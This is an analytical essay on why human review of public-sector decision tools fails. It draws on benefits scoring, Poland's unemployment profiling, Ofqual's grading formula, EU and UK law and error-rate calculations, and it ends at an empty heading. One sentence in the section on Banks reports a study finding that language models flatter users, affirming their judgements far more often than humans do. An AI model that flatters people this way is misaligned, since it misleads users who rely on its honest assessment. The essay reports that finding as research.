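# Why human oversight of AI fails in public decision-making when staff cannot correct the tool

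## What human review of government AI is meant to do

Public agencies use software to help decide who receives a benefit, which families a child-protection team investigates, whom the police treat as a suspect and which visa applications need a closer look. Some of this software learns patterns from past records, which is what people usually mean by AI today. Some only applies rules that officials wrote in advance, and several of the best-documented failures involve this simpler kind. With both kinds, governments usually assign an official to check the software's output in a person's case, before or after it takes effect. This check is *human review*. It is one form of human oversight, which also includes monitoring a tool over time and stepping in when it goes wrong.

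Agencies often defend their AI tools by pointing to human review, and their use of AI is growing. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) that eleven agencies listed 1,110 uses of AI in 2024, up from 571 the year before. Those totals include office uses that don't affect any individual's case, so they don't measure how many people the tools score.

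### One claim, from purchase to letter

Take an invented but ordinary case. A woman who works part-time claims help with her rent, and a risk score flags her claim.

Two years before she applies, the benefits agency decides to buy a tool that scores claims for the risk of error or fraud. Senior managers write the specification, procurement officials run the tender, and a software company builds a model from old claims. Together they decide what the score is for, which records it uses, how high a score triggers a check, and whether the agency may change the model itself or must pay the company to do it. This stage is *adoption*, when an agency chooses to buy or build a tool and decides what to use it for and on what terms. The people who can change the outcome at this stage are the managers, the company and, above them, a minister or a legislature; this agency does not consult its caseworkers.

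When the claim comes in, the tool compares the claimant's declared income with payroll records, finds that they disagree, and gives her a score of 82 out of 100. Managers set the threshold at 70, so her file goes to a caseworker and her first payment is delayed. She is already without that money, although no official has yet decided anything about her in particular.

*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) is a briefing on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions. It recommends that a welfare system recognise files in which income records conflict with declared income, alert a human operator and, where necessary, hand the case over. It also recommends that tools show a confidence level and a clear rationale for each output.

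The scoring software is a *decision-support tool*, which scores, ranks, summarises or recommends while an official formally decides. The caseworker is one of the *frontline staff*, a group that includes police officers, judges and others who apply public policy to individual people. His screen shows the score, a two-word reason ("income mismatch") and the claimant's payslips. He can follow the tool and refuse the claim, ask her for more documents, or *override* the tool, which means deciding this one case differently from its output. He notices from the payslips that her employer reported the same month's wages twice, so he overrides the score and releases the payment, making a *case correction*, which puts right one wrong output.

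Next month the employer reports twice again, as do forty other firms that use the same payroll package. Each duplicate produces another high score and leaves another tenant waiting for money. Stopping this requires a *system correction*, which means changing, suspending or withdrawing the tool or rule that produces the wrong outputs. The caseworker can report the fault, but neither he nor his team leader can rewrite the rule that matches payroll records to claims. The agency's data unit could rewrite it if the contract allows, or the company could for a fee. The managers who bought the tool could also switch it off.

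Suppose instead that he is in a hurry, misses the duplicate and agrees with the score. The claimant receives a letter refusing her claim on the grounds that she failed to declare all her income. It carries the agency's name and perhaps the caseworker's, but doesn't mention the score. She can ask the agency to have a second official reconsider her claim, and then appeal to a tribunal. Either may reverse the refusal. But unless a court rules on the tool itself, a reversal corrects only her case. The matching rule stays the same, so the forty-first tenant gets the same letter.

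### What the reviewer is there to supply

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) traces the demand for human review to two worries about automated decisions. One is that the tools make mistakes, and that some are biased against women, minorities and people on low incomes. The other is that software follows its rules even when a case calls for different treatment. Policymakers expect the reviewer to address both problems, and they also want a person who can be held accountable for the result.

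The reviewer's most obvious job is to catch errors, as the caseworker did with the doubled wages. He could do so only because he had the payslips, which showed something the tool had missed. A reviewer who sees only a score has no independent reason to doubt it, however conscientious.

Attention to circumstances is different because the tool may be right on its own terms. Suppose the payroll record was accurate, but the woman's extra wages went into an account that a violent former partner controls. A caseworker who pays her anyway is making an exception, and whether he should depends on what the benefit is for. Green draws on the political scientist Michael Lipsky, who described an "essential paradox" in frontline work, which is that staff must treat everyone alike under fixed rules and also respond to each person's situation. No neutral formula sets the balance between the two. Governments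 often buy these tools to reduce staff discretion and make decisions more consistent. The agency in the example is therefore relying on caseworkers' discretion to protect the claimant after buying a tool to limit it.

This difference also affects how to read research on overrides. A study that compares each override with what later happened can show whether staff catch prediction errors, but not whether an exception was justified, since the person who made it may have agreed with the prediction.

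The wish to have someone answerable for a decision comes from older ideas about fair procedure. A person who loses a benefit should be able to learn why, give her side and challenge the decision, and that requires an official who can give reasons and change his mind. The caseworker can explain why he believed the payroll record, but not why the cutoff is 70, because he did not set it. The EDPS briefing warns against using a human's presence to deflect accountability for what the system does.

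### Three kinds of policy

Green collected laws, bills and official guidance from around the world to find out what governments require. He added manuals, policies and court rulings on two controversial kinds of US tool: scores that predict whether criminal defendants will offend again, and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps staff in a Pennsylvania county decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. Of the 41 documents, 23 were proposed or enacted laws, 8 were guidance and 10 concerned the two kinds of tool. He sorted them by the central principle each applied to the human role.

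Twenty of the 41 policies, all of them laws or bills, restrict decisions based "solely" on automated processing. These restrictions are modelled on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Kenya and Argentina, among others, have a similar default ban, while Brazil and Uganda allow such decisions but give the people affected certain protections. Twelve of these policies include a right to human review of the decision afterwards. In the rent case, a law of this type would matter most if the agency sent the refusal with no caseworker involved. Green objects that most high-stakes public tools already have a human in the process, so restrictions on "solely" automated decisions do not apply to them.

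Another fourteen documents require that officials have discretion to depart from the tool. These include all ten documents about the US risk scores. Allegheny County stresses that its supervisors have "full discretion over call screening decisions". Northpointe, the company that developed the COMPAS score for criminal defendants, encourages staff to override the score where their professional judgement differs. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted the use of COMPAS in sentencing on the basis that judges would exercise their own discretion over it. These assurances of discretion come largely from those who built, ran or approved a tool already under public criticism.

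The remaining seven documents call for "meaningful" human input. This is meant to prevent agencies from getting around a ban on solely automated decisions by having an official routinely approve the tool's output. European data protection authorities wrote in 2018 that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". Washington State requires "meaningful human review" when its agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions. None of the seven documents defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green found that they agree on some elements. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree with the tool, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without relying on the tool's output.

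The EDPS has since defined meaningful and effective oversight for its own briefing, though it says this is not a legal interpretation. Oversight is meaningful when active human involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions, and effective when it has a tangible good effect on outcomes. This is a stricter standard than a list of powers. An agency can easily write "may override" into a job description, but to learn whether its reviewers improve decisions, it would have to compare decisions made with and without them.

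### What current law requires of the reviewer

Article 22 of the GDPR, or *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by EU or national law. Under the first two exceptions, people have at least the right to human intervention, to express their view and to contest the decision. Public agencies will more often rely on the third, which requires only that the authorising law contain "suitable measures" to protect the person and does not list human intervention as a minimum.

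Article 22 does not describe the reviewer. Regulators and courts decide how much human involvement takes a decision outside its scope. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision when the recipient draws strongly on it. Having a caseworker who nearly always follows the score may therefore not be enough to keep a system outside Article 22.

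Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed altering it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The campaign network European Digital Rights reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the change. The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks on a final text had to wait until the European Parliament agreed its own position, White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

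The EU's AI Act comes much closer to a job description. Article 14 concerns how companies design "high-risk" systems, a category that includes tools for judging eligibility for public benefits. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the supplier must deliver the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
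- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its silence, with too little independent checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation to disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, Article 26(2) requires the agency using the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. Under Article 26(11), the agency must also tell people that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them, so the claimant in the example would at least learn that the tool existed.

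Article 26 contains no test for "authority". A caseworker may have written permission to override a score but miss a target or face an awkward talk with his supervisor if he uses it. Or he may override the score freely, but the same wrong score comes back a month later. *Authority to correct*, in the full sense, is permission that staff can use in practice, without penalty, to make corrections that last.

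These duties do not bind agencies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them, citing late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2026), sets 2 December 2027 as the new date for uses on the Act's list of sensitive areas, which includes benefit tools. Systems already in service by then come under the duties only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The agency in the example could therefore run its scoring tool unchanged until August 2030, when Articles 14 and 26 would apply to it.

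The same amending law loosened a training duty already in force. Agencies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough to work with it. Now they must "take measures to support" that understanding, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

The United Kingdom took a different direction when section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the British version of Article 22. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*, section 80 took effect on 5 February 2026, and the reforms that came with it are the largest departure from EU data protection law since Brexit. Section 80 does not apply to decisions made before that date. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a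 more permissive system based on safeguards.

Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the result. The Act does not set out what skills, time or powers make involvement meaningful, though ministers may specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. The UK's data protection regulator opened a consultation on new guidance on 31 March 2026.

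If a significant decision is solely automated, the agency must inform the person and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved. The agency therefore has a legal reason to describe its caseworker's review as meaningful, whether or not the caseworker ever catches an error.

The Act also sets different standards for different parts of the state. Police forces and other law enforcement bodies may withhold the safeguards where that is necessary to protect an investigation or public security, provided they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. In those cases, human review replaces informing the person. The standard for the intelligence services is lower still, because a decision does not count as "entirely automated" if the process merely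 includes an opportunity for a human to accept, reject or influence it.

US federal agencies are subject to Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, roughly, AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must provide suitable human oversight and accountability for this AI, train the staff who operate it and, where appropriate, offer timely human review to people who want to appeal. They had a year to adopt these practices, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive them in writing. The memorandum does not bind states, counties or cities, which run most American policing and child protection.

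Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which applies to federal agencies, ties the human role to the likely impact of the decision. In the 2021 wording that Green quotes, decisions with a high or very high impact need "specific human intervention points" along the way, and "the final decision must be made by a human". These requirements establish who decides, but not whether that person has the relevant records, such as payslips, or enough time to read them.

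Each of these rules relies in some way on an official to stand between the tool and the claimant, but none lets the caseworker in the rent case change the tool's rule that flagged the claimant. There are three competing explanations for why review so often fails to stop the wrong letter. The first is that staff lack power. They see the errors but cannot correct them, or their corrections bring penalties or do not last. The second is that staff judge the tool poorly, following it when it is wrong and overruling it when it is right, so more freedom to override it would not help much. The third is that responsibility sits in the wrong place, because the agency that adopted the tool makes the most important decisions, while people who had no part in choosing it are expected to catch its mistakes.

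## The view that staff lack the power to correct the tool

The caseworker in the rent example corrected one claim, but forty other tenants still waited for their money. People who think human review fails because staff lack power see his position as normal. If they are right, training staff to be more alert will achieve little. The agency would do better to give staff the authority to correct the tool and to involve them early enough to influence how it works.

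### Four things a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, base their definition of an effective reviewer on the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. A reviewer can reliably avert a harm only if four conditions hold: some available action would avert it (causal power), she knows about both the harm and the action (epistemic access), she is able to go through with the action (self-control), and she wants to (fitting intentions). By this definition, a reviewer who lacks any one of these is ineffective.

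Staff may be unable to intervene even when the screen has a button for it. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a choice that only seems to make a difference, such as a broken stop button or a report that nobody considers. The power a reviewer needs depends on the tool. They suggest that for software that ranks university applicants, a reviewer may need only to disregard a ranking and report faults to the supplier. The caseworker can disregard a score, but his power to correct the rule that matches payroll records is a pseudo-option if nobody has to act on his fault report.

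An override that takes a page of justification and irritates a supervisor is still a real option, so staff who avoid it do not lack causal power in the strict sense. Much of the evidence for powerlessness concerns overrides of this kind. Supporters of this view therefore need a broader definition of power that accounts for how difficult or unpleasant it is to use.

A reviewer also needs to know roughly what the tool is doing, how she can intervene and what will follow if she does. Courts in the Basque Country have used a scale, first developed for the police, that rates the risk of severe partner violence. According to the EDPS, judges and police officers often lacked the training to interpret its results and were unsure how to use them. Reviewers also need enough time, because someone with seconds to answer a warning may be unable to read any of the records she needs, even if she has them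 all.

Sterz and colleagues define self-control as the reviewer's ability to choose a course of action and carry it out. She lacks this ability if she is badly short of sleep, or if the work is so dull that anyone's attention would drift. The EDPS restated the four conditions in its 2025 briefing but replaced self-control with *agency*, the reviewer's ability to override the tool when appropriate without fear of open or unspoken consequences from her employer. Agency suits a welfare office better because a caseworker is more likely to fear the consequences for himself of overriding a fraud warning that later proves right than to fall asleep while reviewing a claim.

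Staff can have the wrong intentions without any malice. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must watch a hiring tool for unfairness and also invite only the best candidates. If she can correct the unfairness only by inviting people who look weaker on paper, her two duties conflict. Performance targets create a similar conflict, as they did in Robodebt, Australia's rule-based scheme for recovering welfare debts. The EDPS also cites experiments on hiring and lending decisions that the European Commission's research centre ran with 1,400 professionals. The professionals tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, whether or not anyone had spelled those interests out.

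Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder a reviewer. Ten of them concern the tool's design or the working environment, which the supplier and the agency control. Even personal factors such as motivation and exhaustion depend partly on the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which combines design workshops with the psychology of work, similarly argues that a satisfying job with some autonomy could make good intentions more likely, although designers cannot keep out reviewers who mean harm or have conflicting interests.

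Sterz and colleagues also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so an agency cannot make a reviewer responsible just by naming her. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. Overseeing a drone is very different from working in a benefits office, but staff with no real options may likewise come to feel that they don't understand their cases.

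These four conditions are a definition, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately left words like "sufficient" vague so that it would fit many settings. The definition explains how a reviewer can be formally in place and still ineffective, but it cannot establish which condition fails most often in real offices.

### How much authority could change

A simple calculation shows why supporters of this view care more about authority than about vigilance:

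errors corrected = wrong outputs × share reviewed × chance of noticing × chance that a noticed error is changed

In a hypothetical example, a tool produces 10,000 decisions, of which 500 are wrong, and staff review all of them. They notice 60 per cent of the errors, or 300. Because overriding the tool is awkward, they change only 20 per cent of the errors they notice. Review corrects 60 errors, and 440 people still receive a wrong decision.

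| Situation | Errors noticed | Noticed errors changed | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 20% | 60 | 440 |
| Better training | 90% | 20% | 90 | 410 |
| Perfect vigilance | 100% | 20% | 100 | 400 |
| More authority | 60% | 80% | 240 | 260 |
| Training and authority | 90% | 80% | 360 | 140 |

Raising the chance that staff notice an error to 90 per cent lifts the number corrected to 90, while instead raising the chance that they change a noticed error to 80 per cent lifts it to 240. This comparison slightly favours authority, because the chance of change quadruples while the chance of noticing rises by only half. The row for perfect vigilance is a fairer test. If staff change only one in five of the errors they notice, they can correct at most 100 of the 500, even if they notice every one.

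But authority matters more here only because it is scarcer than the ability to notice errors. If staff noticed 20 per cent of the errors and changed 80 per cent of those, the agency should spend its money on training them to notice more.

The formula also leaves out the 9,500 correct outputs. Staff will sometimes doubt these too, and with more authority they will change more of them. Suppose staff act on mistaken doubts as readily as on sound ones, and every error does equal harm. Review does more harm than good once staff wrongly doubt more than 300 of the correct outputs, or about 3 per cent. That threshold is the same whether they act on a fifth of their doubts or four-fifths. More authority increases the effect of both good and bad judgement, so the case for it depends on how sound staff's doubts are, and research on the quality of overrides calls their soundness into question.

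When a fault recurs, correcting individual cases, even frequently, is a poor substitute for correcting the system. If one bad rule causes the 500 errors and runs every month, staff with the greater authority still leave 260 uncorrected each month, or 3,120 over a year. Someone who repaired the rule after the first month would prevent 5,500 errors in the remaining 11 months.

### Poland's profiling of unemployed people

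Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used government-supplied software that sorted unemployed people into three groups. Its use came close to a natural test of giving staff an override button. The software added up points by a fixed formula, so it was rule-based automation rather than machine learning.

*Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by the University of Warsaw sociologists Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes how the tool worked. It filled in eight of its 24 questions from data the job centre already held, such as age, sex and education. A counsellor interviewed the claimant and answered the rest by choosing from fixed lists, in which each answer had a score. The totals measured the person's "distance from the labour market" and "job readiness". On the ministry's advice, counsellors hid the lists from claimants, because officials feared that people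 would give false answers to get more help.

The result decided what help a person could apply for, and nobody could appeal against it. Profile I was for people likely to find work soon, who could get a limited range of help, including grants to start a business. Profile II offered the widest choice of programmes. Profile III was for people with the lowest "employment potential". They were excluded from all the regular programmes, and the special programmes meant for them hardly existed. The researcher Jędrzej Niklas, writing in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, put Profile I at 2 to 5 per cent of the unemployed, Profile II at two-thirds and Profile III at around 30 per cent, including people with chronic illness, disabilities or addictions.

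The counsellor formally made the final decision and could change the profile, but she had to type a justification, and a message reminded her that the system recorded every change. The ministry could inspect these records. According to a ministry report cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 49.3 per cent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, but they had changed only 0.58 per cent of all profiles. Later research put the share higher, though still below 4 per cent.

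Lack of time was one reason. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. In one short-staffed office, counsellors profiled 60 to 70 people a day at about seven minutes each, which alone fills a working day. Ministry data put the average interview at 5.2 minutes in December 2014, and in 2015, 69 per cent of interviews lasted four minutes or less. A counsellor who wrote a justification had less time for the next person in the queue.

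Fear also discouraged staff from overriding the tool. Niklas reports that staff expected trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned an override. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or even banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The EDPS also reports that staff lacked enough training and clear guidance on when to depart from the tool. Staff under a ban had an override button they were not allowed to use, while other staff could use it but had good reasons not to. The reform also paid job centres for good results, which encouraged staff to steer help towards claimants who looked promising.

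A low override rate proves little, since staff should rarely override a tool that is rarely wrong. Nobody could say how often this tool was wrong, because the ministry had tuned the formula to put roughly the planned share of people into each group, leaving no independent standard for a correct profile. The staff's own opinion is better evidence. Niklas cites a government evaluation in which 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted it changed. Staff can dislike a tool without spotting its mistakes, but this much discontent alongside so few overrides suggests that they were holding back from correcting it.

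Counsellors still had some power, however. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, found that counsellors who disliked the algorithm often worked around it without openly correcting it. Their earlier article gives examples. The question about obstacles to finding work had 22 possible answers, but none for homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor described ticking "too much competition" for a homeless person whose main problem was having no address. Another strategy was to decide that a person belonged in profile III and make sure she ended up there, whatever the score.

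Overrides therefore understate how much influence staff had. But when staff corrected a result by choosing a convenient answer, they left no record of the correction, so the ministry could not learn from it that the list lacked an option. The workarounds also did not always help the claimant, since profile III meant almost no support. *How Context Matters*, a more recent study of the same tool, attributes how staff oversaw it to policy, organisational, professional and technological factors. Earlier research had concentrated on the rival explanation, the limits of human thinking.

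Organisations outside the job centres corrected the system. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, went to court to obtain the questions and scoring rules, and published them. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the tool ineffective and potentially discriminatory. It scored women differently from men and was more likely to put single mothers, disabled people and rural residents in profile III. The Human Rights Commissioner took the matter to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have specified what data the tool could use. The government then decided to abolish profiling by December 2019. The court objected to who had made the rules, so it would have ruled the same way on a perfectly accurate tool.

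### Who decides before the tool arrives

Polish counsellors could at least change a profile, but the EDPS reports that the expert External Advisory Group at Ofqual, England's exams regulator, had no power to alter how Ofqual applied its grading formula in 2020. Ofqual used the formula after the pandemic led ministers to cancel that summer's exams. It was a statistical formula, again not machine learning, that adjusted students' grades using each school's past results. About 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students suffered disproportionately. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the formula, but met with non-disclosure agreements and little engagement. Ministers abandoned the calculated grades within days of the A-level results, after public protest.

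These advisers were not frontline staff and did not check individual grades. But the Ofqual case illustrates how expert advice cannot protect anyone if the advisers have no power to change the formula.

The same question arises whenever an agency adopts a tool. In *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) investigated how US agencies decide which tools to adopt. They identified 19 agencies that had used or considered AI tools in services such as child welfare, and three took part. The researchers held 90-minute sessions with 16 people: six agency leaders, six research and development staff, two frontline managers and two frontline workers. They asked only the leaders and developers how they had decided on past tools, because the frontline managers and workers had taken no part in such decisions.

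Leaders and developers who favoured new tools spoke of "convincing" frontline workers of the tools' value, and regarded workers' worries as widespread and stubborn. But frontline staff who had helped pilot the tools gave Kawakami and colleagues different reasons for their concerns from those the leaders had attributed to them. An agency in this position may spend months answering objections nobody has raised, then deploy the tool without addressing its staff's actual concerns.

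People higher up did not feel especially powerful either. Some said that procurement contracts gave companies little reason to be open about how they had built and tested a tool, so the agency could not examine the tool's ethical problems. Others had asked for more community involvement or more careful design, but colleagues had sometimes ignored them. The study was small, and the agencies' own contacts chose whom the researchers met. The accounts of four frontline workers therefore cannot establish how common such exclusion is, but they do show how it can happen in an agency that believes it is listening.

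Technical staff can also end up making policy. *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions* (2024), a study of public-sector projects, cites earlier research in which discretion moved from officials to developers, often making developers the main decision-makers. This can exclude people without technical knowledge from important choices about a system. In the rent example, whoever wrote the matching rule made a judgement about claimants by deciding that two payroll entries in one month meant undeclared income, although this probably looked like a coding detail.

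Giving caseworkers a say before launch could change every term in the calculation above. They handle payslips all day, so they may already know that one payroll package reports wages twice. Suppose their advice removed 200 of the 500 errors before launch and nothing else improved. Review would correct 36 of the remaining 300 and leave 264. That is almost the same as the 260 left after quadrupling the chance that staff change an error they notice.

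Staff could also influence how overrides work. A caseworker might choose a reason from a short list, or have to write a statement that the software flags to the ministry. Because staff would have to use the process, they are well placed to say which option they would avoid. They could also ask who receives fault reports and how soon that person must reply.

They could also raise the issue of workload. The Polish ministry added profiling to counsellors' duties without easing the staff shortage, and anyone who had worked in a busy job centre could have predicted the four-minute interviews.

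These benefits are plausible, but neither the Polish research nor the US interviews compare agencies that consulted their staff with agencies that did not.

### What the law offers workers

The EU's AI Act gives some workers a right to be told about a tool, but not to shape it. Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers' representatives and affected workers before putting a high-risk system into service or using it at the workplace. The duty covers workers who will be "subject to" the system, so a caseworker who only operates a scoring tool may not qualify. He has a better argument if the software also monitors his overrides, as it did in Poland. The employer only has to give notice before use, which can be long after the agency has signed the contract. Like the rest of Article 26, this duty will not apply to benefits agencies before December 2027.

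An older EU law, the 2002 directive on informing and consulting employees, sets a stronger formal requirement. Employers must consult, with the aim of reaching agreement, on decisions likely to substantially change how work is organised. But the directive covers only organisations that carry out an economic activity, and a ministry or benefits office exercising public powers generally does not. Whether caseworkers have a right to be consulted therefore depends largely on national law and collective agreements.

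The EDPS recommends more than either law requires. It wants workers' representatives and affected communities to have "a seat at the table" when organisations design and deploy these systems. One reason is that people who helped to shape a system may be more motivated to oversee it well.

### Relationships around the reviewer

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, thinks that research and regulation focus too narrowly on one person facing one machine. She argues that a reviewer's ability depends on relationships with colleagues, developers and the people their decisions affect. She sees expertise as something people produce together, so an agency cannot simply give it to a single reviewer.

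In the rent example, the caseworker has seen one duplicate payslip. If he mentions it at lunch and three colleagues have seen the same thing, the data unit will find the pattern much harder to dismiss than a single case. Banks worries that AI tools discourage such conversations, because a precise-looking score gives staff less reason to ask for advice. She also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49 per cent more often than humans did, and users preferred the flattering models. That finding concerns chatbots and may not apply to a risk score on a claims screen.

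Banks wants developers to study how staff work, as well as consulting individual experts. She also thinks professionals can still help to choose and repair data, monitor models and explain their outputs. Her essay does not test its theory, but the theory helps to explain why a right to override may disappoint, since no caseworker can change a rule alone.

Sceptics may answer that consulting staff can be as ineffective as asking them to review decisions, and the Polish case supports them. The ministry included managers and frontline workers from eight job centres in the team that drafted the questionnaire, and 24 job centres tried it out, but the published version still had no answer option for homelessness. Some of the staff involved shared the ministry's belief that many people registered only to get health insurance, and thought it right to keep them out of the regular programmes. These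 staff did not necessarily represent the views of other counsellors, let alone those of claimants.

Consultation also goes out of date. In 2015, when the tool was already in use, the ministry adjusted the formula to change the planned share of people in each group. It expected the change to affect hundreds of thousands of people, but neither parliament nor the public knew about it.

Supporters of the powerlessness view can reply that consultation fails for the same reasons as review. The people an agency consults also need the means to change something, enough information, freedom to object and a commitment to the people the tool will affect. Ofqual's advisers lacked the means, and some of the Polish team may have lacked the commitment. This reply is consistent, but it makes the remedy more demanding. Caseworkers would need a say before the agency signs the contract and again whenever the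 tool changes, and managers would have to be willing to drop a feature or the whole purchase in response.

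## The view that staff judge the tool poorly even when free to overrule it

Suppose the benefits agency removes every obstacle to an override. Caseworkers can change a score with one click, their managers welcome it, and the data unit fixes any problem caseworkers report. People who think staff judge the tool poorly would still expect little improvement and perhaps some harm, because they think caseworkers would accept many of the wrong scores and overturn right ones.

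Green concludes from research on courts, policing and laboratory tasks that people are "bad at judging the quality of algorithmic outputs" and usually depart from a tool's advice at the wrong times. If he is right, an agency that makes overrides easier will get more of them without getting better decisions.

### Why checking is hard

Automation bias leads to errors of omission and errors of commission. An *error of omission* happens when the reviewer misses a problem because the tool did not flag it. In the rent example, a claim with a forged tenancy agreement might score only 12, and a caseworker who trusts low scores would pay it without opening the attachment. If the agency sends claims below the threshold of 70 straight to payment, its own rule causes the omission. An *error of commission* happens when the reviewer acts on wrong advice despite evidence against it, as the hurried caseworker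 did when he refused the claim even though the duplicate wages were in front of him. Green cites research in which London police officers using live facial recognition judged the system's matches correct about three times as often as they were.

People also make the opposite mistake, called *algorithm aversion*. After seeing a tool fail, they may prefer their own judgement even when they know the tool is more accurate. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, point out that the evidence for these tendencies comes from different kinds of work. Researchers have mostly studied automation bias in cockpits, medical diagnosis and control rooms, where there is a fact to discover, and aversion in forecasting, where nobody can know the outcome and even an excellent tool is sometimes wrong. A caseworker who reviews forecasts every day will see many failures,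 and may lose faith in a tool that still predicts better than he does.

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". An organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than its staff, then asks the same staff to supervise the machine. Automating the easy parts of a job can also make the remaining parts harder, and staff who no longer practise the whole task lose the skill they need to spot a fault. Green applies this to risk scores and argues that checking a prediction is harder than making one. A caseworker predicting whether a claimant has hidden income needs only his own estimate, but to check a score of 82 he also needs to know why it differs from his estimate and which is more likely to be right for this sort of claimant.

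The argument that staff judge the tool poorly is strongest for forecasts. It is weaker for faults that are much easier to check than to find. For example, anyone who looks at the payslips can see when an employer has reported the same wages twice.

The EDPS recommends explanations, but Green cites experiments in which they did not help people use predictions well, and some increased trust in wrong recommendations. In one experiment this happened even when the explanation had no connection with how the tool worked. In another, people who could see inside a model became worse at noticing its errors. The rent case suggests how explanations might mislead staff. "Income mismatch" is a true description of the two records, so it makes a wrong score look well founded and gives the caseworker a reason to stop reading.

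A score can also change a decision without anyone deferring to it. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions that Green describes, judges, law students and members of the public gave risk more weight relative to other considerations after seeing a risk score, without realising it.

People can still benefit from advice they use badly. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Yiling Chen in which participants predicted defendants' behaviour. Those who saw an algorithm's advice were more accurate than those who did not, but they were still significantly less accurate than the algorithm itself.

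### Counting the right decisions that reviewers spoil

In the earlier example, staff noticed 300 of 500 wrong outputs, and review did net harm once they also objected to more than 300 of the 9,500 right ones, or about 3.2 per cent. That assumed they were equally likely to act on sound and mistaken objections, in which case:

net errors removed = chance of acting on an objection × (sound objections − mistaken objections)

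The table shows what happens on either side of the break-even point. A minus sign means that review adds errors.

| Right outputs staff object to | Mistaken objections | Net errors removed, acting on 20% of objections | Net errors removed, acting on 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 41 | 164 |
| 2% | 190 | 22 | 88 |
| 3.2% | 304 | −1 | −3 |
| 5% | 475 | −35 | −140 |
| 10% | 950 | −130 | −520 |

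The more authority staff have, the more their review changes the number of wrong decisions, but whether that number rises or falls depends on their judgement. In the bottom row, an agency that gave staff more authority would end with 1,020 wrong decisions, more than twice as many as with no review, even though these staff notice most of the tool's errors and object to only one in ten of its right answers.

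The margin is narrow because the tool produces far more right outputs than wrong ones, and it gets narrower as the tool improves. If 100 of the 10,000 outputs are wrong and staff notice 60 per cent of those, they can object to only 0.6 per cent of the right ones before their objections do more harm than good. If 2,000 are wrong and staff notice the same share, they can object to 15 per cent. Review therefore helps most when a tool makes many errors, but an agency should probably not have bought such a tool.

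Changing either of two assumptions could raise the threshold in the reviewers' favour. If a team leader approves sound objections twice as often as mistaken ones, staff can object to 6.3 per cent of right outputs before review does harm. The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. If leaving a wrong output in place does three times as much harm as spoiling a right one, the threshold rises to about 9.5 per cent. An agency could reasonably accept more errors in total if they were less harmful, but it would have to make that choice openly, since it cannot settle the matter by studying accuracy.

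### Judges who overrule pretrial scores

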